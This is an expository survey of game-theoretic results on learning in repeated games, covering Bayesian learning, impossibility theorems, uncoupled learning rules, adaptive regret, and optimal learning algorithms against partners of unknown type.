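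A short calculation shows why a grain is enough. Let $w$ be the learner's current weight on some strategy, $q$ the probability that this strategy gave to the partner's latest action, and $P$ the probability that the learner gave to that action overall. By Bayes' rule the new weight is

$$w' = \frac{w\,q}{P}.$$

If the partner's real strategy involves no randomness, $q$ is always 1. Each time the partner does something the learner thought less likely than not, $P$ is below 1/2 and the weight on the real strategy more than doubles. If that weight starts at 1/1,000, ten doublings would take it past 1, which is impossible. The learner can therefore be surprised in this way at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

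Kalai and Lehrer show that play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player maximises their own expected payoff and their prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it assigns positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. Neither player has to know the other's payoffs.

That equilibrium may still be a poor one, because players learn only about situations that actually arise. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, and each player is so confident that the other always defects that trying cooperation doesn't seem worth the risk. Both then defect in every round, and each predicts the other's moves perfectly. Each might be willing to return any cooperation the other offered, but neither ever finds out, so each gets 1 less per round than under mutual cooperation.

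### Two learners who try to predict each other

The grain of truth is harder to secure when the partner is also learning. The partner's behavior then depends on its beliefs about the learner's strategy, so the learner's prior must give weight to those beliefs. But the learner's strategy itself depends on that prior. Loftin and Oliehoek describe this circular dependence as a major limitation of the Bayesian approach.

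No prior can give weight to every strategy a partner might use. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a simple argument for this. For any method of forecasting whether a partner will choose Left or Right, there is a possible partner who chooses Left whenever the method puts the chance of Left at one half or less, and Right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. Nachbar asks whether the strategies a learner must leave out can exclude those a sensible partner would choose.

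His main example is matching pennies, in which each player shows Heads or Tails. The *matcher* wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Each player believes that the other either always plays Heads, always plays Tails or tosses a fair coin, and gives each possibility some weight. If the other player did one of these things, these beliefs would be good enough to learn from.

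But neither player will follow any of these strategies. A player who expects to discover the other's habit should wait until then and exploit it. One best response is to play either side in the first round and then always play whatever beats the other's opening move. If both players do this and both open with Heads, the matcher stays with Heads while the other player switches to Tails for good, so the matcher loses every later round. The matcher sees one Heads followed only by Tails, which rules out both fixed habits and leaves only the coin. Against a fair coin both actions do equally well, so the matcher sees no reason to change.

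Nachbar shows that the same thing can happen to players who want the same outcome. Suppose both players win 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they don't, and they hold the same beliefs as before. If one opens with Heads and the other with Tails, each switches to the other's opening move, and they mismatch again. Both conclude that the other is tossing a coin. They can then keep losing 1 each per round when they could both be winning 1. Nachbar acknowledges that they could quickly solve this by talking, but he wants to know what repeated play alone can teach.

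Nachbar proves that letting the players consider more strategies does not fix this as long as the set of strategies they take seriously is *neutral*. Roughly, a neutral set does not depend on the payoffs, treats both players and all actions alike, and includes trivial variants of any strategy it contains, such as the same strategy with Heads and Tails swapped. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, no beliefs then let both players learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find a best response within it. If the players are impatient enough, the result extends to every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than any alternative.

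This is because any predictable strategy in matching pennies has a counter that beats it in every round, and neutrality puts one such counter into the set. A player who could learn to recognise that counter would stop losing to it, so the original strategy was not a best response. More complicated strategies in the set require even more complicated best responses. In the journal version, Nachbar (1997) concludes that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the impossibility result to a large class of repeated games.

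These theorems leave open whether real learners will fail. Nachbar says he has shown only that failure cannot be ruled out, and he makes no claim about how likely it is. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens the requirement so that players need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy that someone might conceivably use. Rational players can then learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. So the two players who keep mismatching do so because their beliefs are badly chosen, and with some other beliefs they would learn to coordinate.

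People also learn by simpler methods, such as *fictitious play*, in which each player counts how often the partner has taken each action and best-responds to those frequencies. The player is in effect assuming that the partner draws each action from fixed odds, which is false if the partner is learning too. In the game where both want to match, suppose one player starts out slightly inclined to expect Heads and the other slightly inclined to expect Tails, so the first plays Heads and the second plays Tails. Seeing the other's action once is enough to reverse each player's expectation, so both switch and mismatch again. They can alternate like this forever. Each sees Heads half the time and believes the other is choosing at random, although any onlooker could predict the next round. Nachbar describes larger games in which the players' beliefs never settle and play runs in cycles that an outside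 analyst can see but the players don't notice.

In all these examples the players know the whole payoff table. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, study players who do not know each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, B buys A an ice cream cone if both choose Heads and a milk shake if both choose Tails. If they choose differently, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who chose Heads. Each player knows only their own tastes, which never change.

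Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. If B is certain to play Heads tomorrow and A predicts this, A will also play Heads for certain. If B predicts that, she will play Tails instead. Good predictions on both sides are therefore possible only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same to her. If the history leads B to expect Heads from A with probability 0.127, her tastes would have to satisfy

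$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

If her tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy this equation is zero. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so she has only finitely many possible forecasts, and the chance that her tastes satisfy the matching equation for any of them is also zero. So in every round, at least one player is predicting badly.

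Much of Foster and Young's proof deals with the more elaborate plans that patient players could follow. The two players' payoffs in their game nearly cancel, so if both predicted well, each would expect to earn about zero. If one of them were then almost certain to take a particular action, the other could predict it and earn more than zero by winning that round. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires an exact tie, this time between playing one action for a long stretch and playing the other.

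Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their actions, once the payoffs have been changed by small random amounts. For almost every draw of payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their next-round forecasts goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. The theorem holds for any prior and any way of learning from observed actions.

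This result has limited bearing on the cost of not knowing a partner's type, because in a zero-sum game a bad prediction moves welfare from one player to the other without destroying any. Foster and Young extend the result to every finite game when the random changes to the payoffs follow a normal distribution, but they show only that prediction then fails with positive probability. It can fail because large enough changes can turn any game into something like matching pennies, which people can rule out if they know that their interests roughly coincide. Players' average behaviour can also look orderly when their predictions are bad. In matching pennies, fictitious play brings the long-run frequencies of Heads and Tails to one half each, as in equilibrium, even though neither player is randomising.

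The argument also depends on players randomising only when actions are exactly tied in value. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational. They hold a hypothesis about the opponent, test it often against recent actions and adopt a new one when it fails. Their strategies only have to be close to best responses, so they can randomise when two actions are close in value but not tied.

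### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Players can also learn without making predictions. Under a *completely uncoupled* learning rule, a player uses only their own past actions and payoffs. The player doesn't know what the others want and may not even see their actions. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) describes an existing rule of this kind that still leads players to the highest total payoff.

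Payoffs under this rule lie between 0 and 1. Each player remembers a usual action and the payoff it brought, and is either content or discontent.

1. A content player repeats the usual action, apart from very rare experiments.
2. If the payoff changes, or after an experiment, the player adopts the latest action and payoff as the new usual ones. With a probability that rises with the payoff $u$, namely $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ for a small number $\varepsilon$, the player is content with them. Otherwise the player becomes discontent.
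3. A discontent player acts at random and becomes content with the latest result with the same probability, $\varepsilon^{1-u}$.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 0.5 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the other player gets nothing. Two discontent players must both become content before play can settle. The probability that both do so after a given outcome is the product of their separate probabilities and depends only on the sum of their payoffs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 1% after mutual cooperation, 0.4% after one-sided defection and 0.06% after mutual defection. A single experiment can upset any of these outcomes, so the players spend most of their time at the one where they are most likely to settle. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the share of time they spend cooperating approaches 100%.

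The general result requires that any group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside it. In such games the long-run cost of not knowing is close to zero, even though nobody ever learns what anyone else wants. The long run may be very long, however, since with two players and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a content player experiments at most once in 10,000 rounds.

All of this assumes that everyone follows the rule. Shah and Marden examine what happens when one player doesn't, and find that a player can lower the total payoff without being hostile. If one player always cooperates, the other in effect chooses between a payoff of 0.5 and one of 0.8, and learns to defect. The total falls from 1 to 0.8, and the cooperator gets nothing. If one player acts at random, the other never settles, so all four outcomes occur equally often and the total averages 0.75.

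No other completely uncoupled rule avoids this in every game. In one of Shah and Marden's examples, a third player always takes the same action, so the first player's payoff doesn't depend on what the second does. The first player chooses between an action worth 0 to them and one worth 0.1. Choosing the action worth 0.1 lowers the second player's payoff by 0.8 in one version of the game and doesn't change it in another. The first player sees the same payoffs in both versions, so no rule based on those payoffs can lead to the right choice in both.

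A self-interested player can also exploit such rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could run the same rule but enter false payoffs, using 0.02 whenever the real payoff is 0.5 and 0.9 whenever it is 0.8. The total then appears to be only 0.52 when both cooperate and 0.9 when that player defects alone. The rule maximises this false total, so the player ends up defecting alone and gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. The other player cannot detect this, since the play would look the same if those payoffs were real. Shah and Marden use this method to prove that every completely uncoupled rule that maximises total welfare gives someone, in some game, a reason to abandon it. If both players distort their payoffs in this way, one of them ends up defecting alone, and the real total is 0.8 instead of 1.

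The trick is a version of the seller's exaggeration in bilateral trade. A rule that serves everyone's preferences relies on information about those preferences that the players control. Shah and Marden suggest that a robust rule may need communication or coordination.

### Judging a learner whose partner reacts

Loftin and Oliehoek consider a single learner who cannot choose the partner's learning rule. Only the partner's strategy is hidden, and they measure welfare only by the learner's own long-run average payoff.

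They measure success by *adaptive regret*. Let $V(\pi, \phi)$ be the learner's expected long-run average payoff from strategy $\pi$ against a partner with strategy $\phi$, and let $E$ be a set of alternatives, such as always taking the same action. Then

$$R^{\text{adapt}}(\pi, \phi) = \max_{e \in E} V(e, \phi) - V(\pi, \phi).$$

Both terms account for the partner's reactions, so a learner who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player has no adaptive regret, although their external regret grows by 1 each round.

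Loftin and Oliehoek first show that some partners make adaptive regret unavoidable. Their example is the grim-trigger partner, who plays safe for good after a single deviation. The learner's payoffs are:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One such partner starts with 1 and expects the learner to play 1 too, and another does the same with 2. If the learner plays 1 first with probability $q$, it can average at most $1+q$ against the partner who expects 1 and $2-q$ against the partner who expects 2. The lower of these averages is highest at $q = 1/2$, where both are 3/2. Always playing the action the partner expects would earn 2 a round, so the learner has an adaptive regret of 1/2 a round against each partner, and further play cannot reduce it.

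This is perhaps too easy a way to show that learning can fail, since the partner never gives the learner a second chance. Loftin and Oliehoek then ask what a learner can achieve with partners who always forgive.

### Forgiving partners

A partner is *flexible* if the learner can find out what an action is worth in the long run by trying it for a limited time, whatever happened before. Formally, each alternative $e$ has a long-run value $\mu_e$, and there are constants $c$ and $r > 1/4$ such that after any history

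$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\bar{u}_s(e) - \mu_e\,\big| \le c\,s^{-r},$$

where $\bar{u}_s(e)$ is the learner's average payoff over the next $s$ rounds of using $e$.

Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to constant cooperation and constant defection. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A learner who switches from defection to cooperation gets 0 once and 2 in each later round, which averages 1.98 over 100 rounds, close to the long-run value of 2. A learner who switches from cooperation to defection gets 3 once and 1 in each later round, which averages 1.02 over 100 rounds. A learner who tries each for 100 rounds can therefore see that cooperation has the higher average payoff, although defection gives more in the first round.

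de Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, built a learning algorithm on this idea. It chooses among a set of candidate strategies, or "experts", and follows each choice for a stretch of rounds before judging it, with longer stretches as the game goes on. Under certain conditions it does as well in the long run as the best expert in the set. It can bring about cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where earlier algorithms of this type ended in mutual defection. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004) develops the approach into a more general method for settings that respond to the learner. Loftin and Oliehoek identify flexibility as a condition under which the 2003 algorithm guarantees zero adaptive regret.

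But many ordinary learning rules, including fictitious play, do not make a partner flexible. Suppose a partner who uses fictitious play wants to coordinate with the learner in the game above, and the learner has played 1 for 100 rounds. If the learner now switches to 2, the partner keeps playing 1 until 2 has become the learner's more frequent action, which takes about another 100 rounds. The learner earns nothing during that time and 2 a round afterwards. After 10,000 rounds of playing 1, the wait would be about 10,000 rounds, so no fixed trial period is long enough for every history. A refinement of the experts approach works when the waiting time grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, but here the waiting time grows in direct proportion to that number.

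The fictitious player still forgives everything eventually. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is *open-ended* if committing to an alternative forever always brings the same long-run average, whatever happened before:

$$V(e, \phi \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

Every flexible partner is open-ended. A partner who uses fictitious play is open-ended whenever both players have the same payoffs and the alternatives are constant actions. A partner who gives up permanently is neither flexible nor open-ended, because the long-run value of an action depends on whether the learner has already deviated.

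### Why no learner succeeds with every forgiving partner

With an open-ended partner, no mistake is permanent and one of the learner's constant actions is best in the long run. One might expect a careful learner to find it. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that none can be sure to. For every $N \ge 3$ there is a game with $N$ actions per player in which, for any learning rule, some open-ended partner leaves the learner with an adaptive regret of at least

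$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2,$$

where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is a positive number that one can make as small as one likes. With 10 actions and a tiny $\delta$, the bound is about 0.32, nearly a third of the highest possible payoff. With three actions it is only about 0.06, and as the number of actions grows it approaches 1/2.

In the proof's game with $N = 10$, both players pick a number from 1 to 10, and the learner earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who picks at random, the learner earns 0.1 a round on average, whatever it does. The difficult partners behave exactly like this random partner until the learner does the right thing.

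A learner who always settles on one number in the end will, against a random partner, almost certainly have settled by some round $\tau$. There are ten numbers, so at least one of them, say 7, is the final choice with probability at most 1/10. A different partner might also pick at random until round $\tau$, but afterwards pick 7 whenever the learner's previous number was 7. Against this partner, always playing 7 would earn 1 a round in the long run. But a learner who has settled on 4 sees exactly what a random partner would have shown, so it never finds out that 7 would pay more. Even if the learner earns the full payoff in the one case in ten where it settles on 7, its average is at most about 0.2. The regret is therefore at least 0.8, less $\delta$.

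A learner who never stops trying new numbers avoids this trap, but a different partner can defeat it. Each time the learner switches to a new number, this partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with it. The partner picks at random for that long, and would then match the number for as long as the learner kept it. Staying with any of the ten numbers would eventually earn the learner 1 a round, but it almost always leaves too early. The partner lowers its chance of misjudging the learner's patience with every switch, which keeps the chance of ever misjudging it below $\delta$. The learner therefore earns about 0.1 a round, a regret of about 0.9. Loftin and Oliehoek note that the algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo keeps exploring in this way, so a partner of this kind can defeat it however long its trial periods become.

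A learner could also choose at random between settling and exploring further. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the learner never settles when playing with a random partner. With ten actions and a negligible $\delta$, the partner who rewards only one number causes a regret of at least $0.8 - \gamma$, and the partner who outwaits the learner causes at least $0.9\gamma$. The learner minimizes the larger of these two bounds by making them equal, at $\gamma \approx 0.42$, which still leaves a regret of about 0.38. Loftin and Oliehoek's formula gives a lower figure of 0.32 because they simplify the algebra when deriving it.

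Both partners look random to the learner, but with one it needs to try other numbers, and with the other it needs to stay longer with whichever number it picks.

Adaptive regret may be too strict because it counts losses from early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek also define *open-ended regret*, which compares the learner with what each alternative could still achieve after the worst possible start. By this measure, the learner who tosses a coin when facing an unforgiving partner has no regret, because it earns 3/2 on average and no action could earn more than 1 after a bad start. But the bound for the number game is unchanged, since a bad start makes no long-run difference with an open-ended partner.

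### How much the impossibility matters

The theorem is about the worst case, in which each learning rule meets a partner that is bad for that rule and knows it completely. The bad partner differs from rule to rule. A learner who picked one number at the start and never changed it would do very well with the partner who outwaits explorers. The cost of not knowing is instead an average over a prior, so a learner whose prior makes such partners unlikely may lose much less than in the worst case.

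These partners also have no obvious reason to behave as they do. Loftin and Oliehoek let the partner follow any strategy and do not consider the partner's own payoffs. If the partner shares the learner's payoff in the number game, a partner who waits for an explorer to stay put also loses 0.9 a round.

Some of these partners may not be computable. To outwait a learner who always keeps exploring, a partner can simulate the learner further and further ahead until it is likely enough that the learner has switched. If the learner may decide at random never to switch again, that probability may never get high enough, and the simulation would run forever. The full theorem therefore applies only if partners can use strategies that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could guarantee zero adaptive regret against every computable, open-ended partner.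 Even if partners must be computable, the theorem still applies to most algorithms in the literature, because they either always settle or always keep exploring, and the difficulty with computation doesn't arise for either kind.

Requiring partners to be flexible would avoid the theorem, but Loftin and Oliehoek think this is the wrong requirement. Even if limits on a partner's computing power guarantee that some trial period is long enough, that period may be far longer than the learner can manage. They propose instead to assume that a partner adapts only for a reason, and they sketch two versions of this assumption.

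In the first, the partner has beliefs about the learner and uses the simplest of the strategies that do best given these beliefs. A partner who is sure that the learner will always play 1 does not need a plan to play safe after a deviation, because always playing 1 earns just as much and is simpler. This assumption therefore excludes the unforgiving partner. If the partner thinks the learner is equally likely to always play 1 or always play 2, a strategy that responds to the learner's choice is worth its extra complexity.

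The other version uses the level-k thinking that Crawford applied to buyers and sellers. Players at the lowest level ignore what the other does. A learner could then assume that the partner reasons only up to some level, and would not need to assume limits on the partner's memory or on how long the partner takes to respond. This assumption could allow for complicated partners while excluding those whose behaviour makes no sense against any plausible learner.

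Either assumption makes the partner's preferences matter again, because whether behaviour is reasonable depends on what the partner wants. In the games Loftin and Oliehoek consider, the two players share a goal that the learner already knows. If the partner's preferences were also hidden, the learner would not know which strategies to rule out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave the search for learning rules with guarantees under either assumption to future work. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues instead assume that the partner is a no-regret learner from a group with shared conventions.

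## Optimal learning rules when the possible types are known

The learner in Loftin and Oliehoek's games knows what its partner wants but not how the partner will behave. In the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learner is instead unsure what the partner wants. It has a list of $k$ types the partner might be, with a probability for each. It announces a learning algorithm, which is a strategy for the repeated game, and can rely on the partner to give the best possible reply over a very long game. If several replies are equally good for the partner, the partner chooses the one the learner prefers.

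The learner is in effect a Stackelberg leader that commits to a learning algorithm instead of a fixed mix of actions. It wants the algorithm that gives it the highest average payoff over the types on its list. It uses the partner's payoff only to predict what the partner will do.

### One game with two possible partners

In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) constructed a small game in which the learner earns a lower payoff because it doesn't know its partner's type. The learner chooses between a safe and a risky action, and the partner chooses between A and B. Half of the partners are what one might call stubborn, and the other half are adaptable.

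| Learner plays | Partner plays | Learner gets | Stubborn partner gets | Adaptable partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | A | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Safe | B | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Risky | A | −32 | 16 | 0 |
| Risky | B | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

A learner that knows its partner is stubborn should play Safe. Stubborn partners earn more from A than from B whatever the learner does, so they play A and the learner gets 1. With an adaptable partner, the learner can announce that it will always play Risky. The partner then gets 0.1 from B and nothing from A, so it chooses B and the learner gets 2. A learner that knows its partner's type averages 1.5 a round.

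When the type is hidden, a stubborn partner still plays A in every round. If the algorithm responds by playing Risky in a share $a$ of the rounds, the learner gets an average of $1-33a$. An adaptable partner could also play A in every round. Because the algorithm reacts only to the partner's actions, it would treat both types the same way, and the adaptable partner would get $1-a$.

The learner would like the adaptable partner to play B against Risky in some share $b$ of the rounds, with Safe and A in the rest. That gives the partner $1-0.9b$, so they will go along with it only if $b$ is at most $a/0.9$. The learner earns $1+b$ from such a partner, and its average over both types is at most

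$$\tfrac12\,(1-33a)+\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{a}{0.9}\right)\approx 1-15.9\,a.$$

The best choice is $a=0$. The learner plays Safe forever and gets 1 a round, so the cost of not knowing is 0.5 a round. This cost persists because both types always play A, so the learner never finds out which one it has met. The adaptable partner hides its type by imitating the stubborn one, much as Aumann and Maschler's informed player sometimes hides the result of the coin toss.

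Most of what the learner loses goes to the partner. An adaptable partner gets 1 a round instead of 0.1, and the two players' total payoff falls only from 2.1 to 2. Averaged over both types, not knowing the partner's type lowers the learner's payoff by 0.5 a round and the total by 0.05.

Being more confident about the type can raise the cost of not knowing it. If 95% of partners are adaptable, a learner who knows the type averages 1.95. One who doesn't know should still play Safe and get 1, because a 5% chance of losing 32 a round outweighs the possible gain. The cost is therefore 0.95. The gamble is worthwhile only when the learner is at least about 97% sure that the partner is adaptable.

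### Turning an algorithm into a menu

The calculation above used only the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs, so it needed no other details of the algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues build their general method on this fact, using a framework they developed in earlier work.

If the learner has $m$ actions and the partner has $n$, each round produces one of $mn$ action pairs. A long game can be summarized by the share of rounds in which each pair occurred, for instance "Safe with A in 90% of rounds and Risky with B in 10%". These shares determine both players' average payoffs, regardless of the order of play. Each sequence of the partner's actions leads to one such list of shares. The *menu* of an algorithm is the set of all lists that the partner can bring about in the long run, including mixtures of them. Announcing an algorithm therefore amounts to offering the partner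 a menu, from which each type picks the list it likes best.

The menu for "always play Safe" contains Safe with A, Safe with B and every mixture of the two. Both types pick Safe with A.

The learner can't offer a menu containing only Risky with B, even though it would like to, because the partner could play A in every round and the menu must contain the result. In general, for every mix of actions the partner might use in all rounds, the menu must contain the result of some mix that the learner could play against it. Any closed set that satisfies this condition and contains all mixtures of its members is the menu of some algorithm. This follows from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on which long-run averages a player can force.

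Adding items to a possible menu always gives another possible menu. The learner can let the partner choose an extra item at the start, agree on a schedule of actions that produces it, and fall back on the original algorithm if the partner departs from the schedule.

At most $k$ items matter, one for each type, so the learner can search for those items directly. This is the same simplification as the revelation principle in bilateral trade. The learner searches over $kmn$ numbers instead of over algorithms, each of which is an endless table of histories and responses. It looks for the best items that meet two conditions. Each type must like its own item at least as much as any other type's, and there must be a fallback that no type prefers to its own item.

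### No-swap-regret as the fallback

The second condition is the hard one to meet, because the learner has to know which fallbacks are possible. It becomes easy to meet if the learner uses only no-regret algorithms.

External regret considers a single replacement for everything the learner did. *Swap regret* allows a different replacement for each action, such as "whenever I played Safe I should have played Risky, and whenever I played Risky I should have played Safe". If $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action, the swap regret after $T$ rounds is

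$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,u(\pi(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\,\big].$$

A *no-swap-regret* algorithm keeps average swap regret close to zero in the long run against any partner. Efficient algorithms of this kind exist. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, made up of the outcomes where the partner plays a fixed mix of actions and the learner best-responds, and mixtures of these outcomes. The menu of every no-regret algorithm contains this menu.

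So a partner who faces any no-regret learner can always obtain at least their own Stackelberg value, by settling on the best fixed mix and letting the learner adapt. It also means that no-swap-regret is the most restrictive fallback available to a no-regret learner. Write $\varphi_i$ for the item meant for type $i$, $\alpha_i$ for the probability of that type, $u_i$ for its payoff, $v_i$ for its Stackelberg value and $u_L$ for the learner's payoff. The best no-regret algorithm solves

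$$\max_{\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,u_L(\varphi_i)\quad\text{with}\quad u_i(\varphi_i)\ge u_i(\varphi_j)\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\varphi_i)\ge v_i\ \text{ for all } i, j,$$

where each item must also leave the learner without external regret. Every condition is linear, so a computer can find the exact optimum in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and types.

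An example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues shows why the learner may want to offer more than the no-swap-regret menu. The version below has names for the actions and one small number filled in, with the learner's payoff listed first.

| | Partner offers | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Learner holds back | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Learner takes all | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| Learner shares | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

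The learner always earns a little more by taking all than by sharing, so a no-swap-regret learner almost never shares. The partner therefore withholds, and the learner gets 3 and the partner 1. Suppose an item is added in which the learner shares and the partner offers in half the rounds, and the learner holds back and the partner withholds in the other half. Both prefer this item because it gives the learner 5 and the partner 2.

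The new item has no external regret, since always taking all against the same partner actions would have earned only 4.6. But it has swap regret, because taking all whenever the learner shared would have added 0.1 in half the rounds. A no-regret algorithm can therefore offer this item unless it also guarantees no swap regret.

The item that helps both players is still not the one a selfish learner would choose. Solving the problem above for this game, once for the learner's payoff and once for the sum of both payoffs, gives:

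| Algorithm | Learner gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| No-swap-regret | 3 | 1 |
| With the half-and-half item | 5 | 2 |
| Best no-regret algorithm for the learner | 6.9 | 1 |
| Best no-regret algorithm for the sum | 6.6 | 2.8 |

The learner's best algorithm leaves the partner exactly as well off as a no-swap-regret algorithm would, and the learner keeps the whole gain. If the learner gave up about 0.3 a round, the partner would gain another 1.8. The same method can find either solution, since it works for any objective that is a concave function of the items, including the sum of payoffs. The optimum that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compute favors the learner only because they chose the learner's payoff as the objective.

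In the game with the stubborn and adaptable partners, the no-regret restriction makes knowing the partner's type worthless. An adaptable partner can play A in every round until the learner settles on Safe, which then gives the partner 1, the most that partner can ever earn. To get 2, the learner would have to keep playing Risky while losing 32 a round, which a no-regret learner won't do. It earns 1 whether or not it knows the type, so its cost of not knowing is zero, but only because the restriction prevents it from benefiting from that knowledge.

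### Without the no-regret restriction

A learner who gives up the no-regret guarantee can threaten more and may earn more, but its best algorithm is harder to find because the possible menus no longer all contain the same fallback. For each candidate set of items, the learner must check whether some algorithm could prevent every type from getting more than its item gives it.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues do this approximately. Their procedure comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff and takes time

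$$\left(\frac{mnk}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(\min(mn,\,k))}.$$

The exponent in the running time depends on the number of action pairs or the number of types, whichever is smaller. The procedure is therefore practical for fairly large games if there are only two types, and for many types if the game is tiny. When both numbers are large, the running time becomes impractically long.

They also prove that the subproblem of deciding whether a suitable fallback exists is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof doesn't rule out an efficient way to find the best algorithm, but such a method would have to avoid this subproblem.

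They found a way around it for a learner who wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type on the list, and who therefore doesn't need the probabilities:

1. Set a target payoff, starting from the highest the learner could conceivably get.
2. For each type, find the outcome that it likes best among those that give the learner at least the target, and offer these outcomes as items.
3. In every round, try to keep each type's average payoff from exceeding what its item gives. To do so, put more weight on the types that are furthest above their limits, and choose a mix of actions that keeps the weighted excess at or below zero whatever the partner does.
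4. If no such mix exists, the target is impossible. Lower it by $\varepsilon$ and start again.

Each round takes only polynomial time, and the learner ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case payoff without having to calculate that payoff in advance. A partner who thinks a target is too ambitious has to show this through their play, so the partner does part of the computation. A partner with little computing power may fail to do so and accept a worse item, which benefits the learner. In the game with two types, every target above 1 fails, because a stubborn partner can always get 16 by playing A. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues leave open whether a similar shortcut exists for the average payoff.

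### When both sides choose their algorithms

In the settings so far, the learner announces its algorithm and the partner then responds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let both players choose algorithms at the same time, and look for Nash equilibria in this choice. The partner knows the game, while the learner has at best an imperfect hint about it.

They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg value. In this equilibrium, the informed player plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, and the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, which leads it to best-respond. The learner has no such guarantee. In the game with the stubborn and adaptable partners, the learner's Stackelberg value averages 1.5, and no equilibrium gives it that much.

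To see why, suppose an equilibrium did. With an adaptable partner, the players would have to play Risky with B in at least half the rounds, and the partner would average at most 0.55. With a stubborn partner, the learner would have to play Safe in at least three quarters of the rounds, or one of the two would gain by switching algorithms. An adaptable partner could then get at least 0.675 by imitating the stubborn one, so it would switch, and the supposed equilibrium isn't one. The learner's payoff can't exceed 1 in any equilibrium of this game, because the partner best-responds to the learner's algorithm just as if the learner had announced it.

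The learner can still fall short when it receives an accurate but imperfect signal about which game it is playing. Suppose the signal reveals the true game with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a random draw from the prior, so that it is right 95% of the time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues raise the payoff of 16 to 304 and the loss of 32 to 608, and the learner again falls short in every equilibrium. Such a game exists for any accuracy below 100%, though the payoffs have to become more extreme as the accuracy rises.

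The learner can fall short even if it discovers the partner's type. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add near-copies of two of the actions to the game, so that in one equilibrium the learner's best response eventually reveals the type. By then the learner is following the partner's lead, and it cannot use what it knows to take the lead itself, because if it did, the partner would have behaved differently from the start. The same difficulty stopped the buyer and seller from making a deal on the second day, after their first offers had revealed that one was possible.

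Information from outside the relationship doesn't have this drawback. If the learner receives increasingly accurate signals that the partner can't influence, there is always an equilibrium in which the learner gets its Stackelberg value. For example, the learner might read a reliable record of the partner's preferences instead of inferring them from how the partner treats it.

This result appears to contradict the view in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that the Stackelberg value is almost always attainable in repeated play, because it assumes a different kind of partner. Earlier results of this kind assume a partner who best-responds to the current round or follows a fixed learning rule, without considering what their actions reveal. Such a partner reveals their type without needing an incentive to. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' partner plans for the whole game, and people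 probably fall somewhere between the two.

If neither player fully knows the game, the player who starts with better information does not necessarily do better. In one example, the learner can identify the game from its own payoffs after one round, while the better-informed player learns nothing from its own payoffs because they are the same in both possible games.

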